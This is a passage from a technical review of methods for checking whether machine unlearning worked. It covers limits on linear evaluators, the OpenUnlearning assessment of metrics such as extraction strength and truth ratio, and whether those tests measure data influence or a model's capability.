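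A simpler experiment shows how the choice of measurements can hide a deletion. Luo and colleagues trained a small model to generate every combination of 16 colours and 16 shapes equally often, then retrained it without one combination at a time. An evaluator received 1,020 outputs from each model. When it counted colours and shapes separately, it couldn't reliably identify any of the 256 deletions, because removing the red circle reduces the number of red outputs just as removing the red triangle does. When it counted combinations in the same outputs, it identified all 256.

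They also prove a limit on evaluators that compute a linear score for each of n possible deletions from the same d measurements. If every other deletion must produce a score no larger than a fraction ρ of the score for the right one, then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

For 256 deletions and ρ = 0.1, at least 73 measurements are necessary. The separate counts contain only 30 independent ones.

Partial deletions are even harder to rule out. With 16 records and requests to delete two of them, a linear score could limit its response to unrelated deletions to 14 per cent of its response to the full deletion. When the comparison also included deletions of only one of the two requested records, that figure could get no lower than 43 per cent. A test that looks reliable against unrelated deletions may therefore fail to distinguish deleting one requested record from deleting both.

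These results limit what anyone can conclude when a test detects no change. If an evaluator can't distinguish a network retrained without a picture from networks trained on that picture, the evaluator can't distinguish perfect unlearning from doing nothing. Removing a whole body of knowledge should usually be easier to detect than removing one picture. But the only sure way to find out which deletions a test can detect is to try the test on models with known deletions, which means using reference models.

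### Checking the metric in advance

Researchers could check the metrics once, on a task small enough for retraining. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 metrics using models known to have or lack certain knowledge, so that others could use the best ones with more confidence where no reference model exists.

The study used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU's 10 per cent forget set. Thirty models were trained on facts about the authors in that set, in forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions. Another thirty were trained on similar material without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the AUC with which it separates the two groups.

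They then tested robustness on unlearned models, drawn from about 400, that a metric had judged to have forgotten the facts and that had lost no more than 20 per cent of their general usefulness. One test trained the unlearned model and a reference model on the forget set:

relearning robustness = rise in the reference's score ÷ rise in the unlearned model's score

with a maximum of 1. If the reference's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, the result is 0.4, which suggests that the metric had missed knowledge still in the weights. The other test stored the weights at lower precision, which adds no knowledge:

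quantisation robustness = score before ÷ score after

again with a maximum of 1. The paper's text labels the two scores the other way round, but only this version penalises a metric whose score jumps. The overall result is a harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. Five of the metrics scored as follows:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
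| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest exactly, did best overall. The truth ratio was best at separating models with the knowledge from those without it, but models that had forgotten the facts by this measure often relearned them quickly. The Min-K% attack, which MUSE uses for its privacy score, was also good at separating the two groups, but simply rounding the weights could change its result.

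Even a good metric doesn't establish what score an unlearned model should get. Dorna and colleagues combined four of the best metrics into a forgetting score, where a higher score means less knowledge. The reference model scored 0.31, while GradDiff, a version of gradient ascent that also trains on retained data, scored 0.97. GradDiff had far overshot the target, but without the reference model it would look like the best method. The overall ranking corrected for this with a privacy score, but that score also required the reference model.

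The results also may not carry over to other tasks. The models learned facts about invented authors during fine-tuning, and a metric that detects those facts may not detect a skill acquired throughout pretraining. The threshold for "forgotten" came from these models, so a different task would need a new one.

### Data influence or capability?

The methods provide evidence about different things:

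| Method | What it tests | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Subset independence (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | Data influence | Samples of known status; activations |
| Swapped game (Tu and colleagues) | Data influence | A second original model; membership attacks |
| Counterfactual memorisation (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues) | Data influence | Many models trained on random subsets |
| Difference-in-differences (Lesci and colleagues) | Data influence | Saved copies; data order; comparable held-out text |
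| Linear erasure (*LEACE*) | Whether a concept is linearly readable | Labelled examples; activations |
| Checked metrics (Dorna and colleagues) | Knowledge of particular facts | Models with and without the knowledge, once |

Luo and colleagues' experiments concern data influence too, since they show when a test can detect that a particular example is missing.

A model could pass all four tests of data influence and still have a hazardous capability that it learned from other documents. The last two methods come closer to testing for a capability, but a model might still be able to perform a task when a concept can't be read from its representations, and recalling facts is only part of most dangerous skills. To use Dorna and colleagues' approach to check a metric for hazardous capabilities, researchers would need models known to have or lack the capability itself. The filtered and unfiltered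 models from *Deep Ignorance* would be a start, although the researchers know for certain only which documents those models trained on, not everything they can do.
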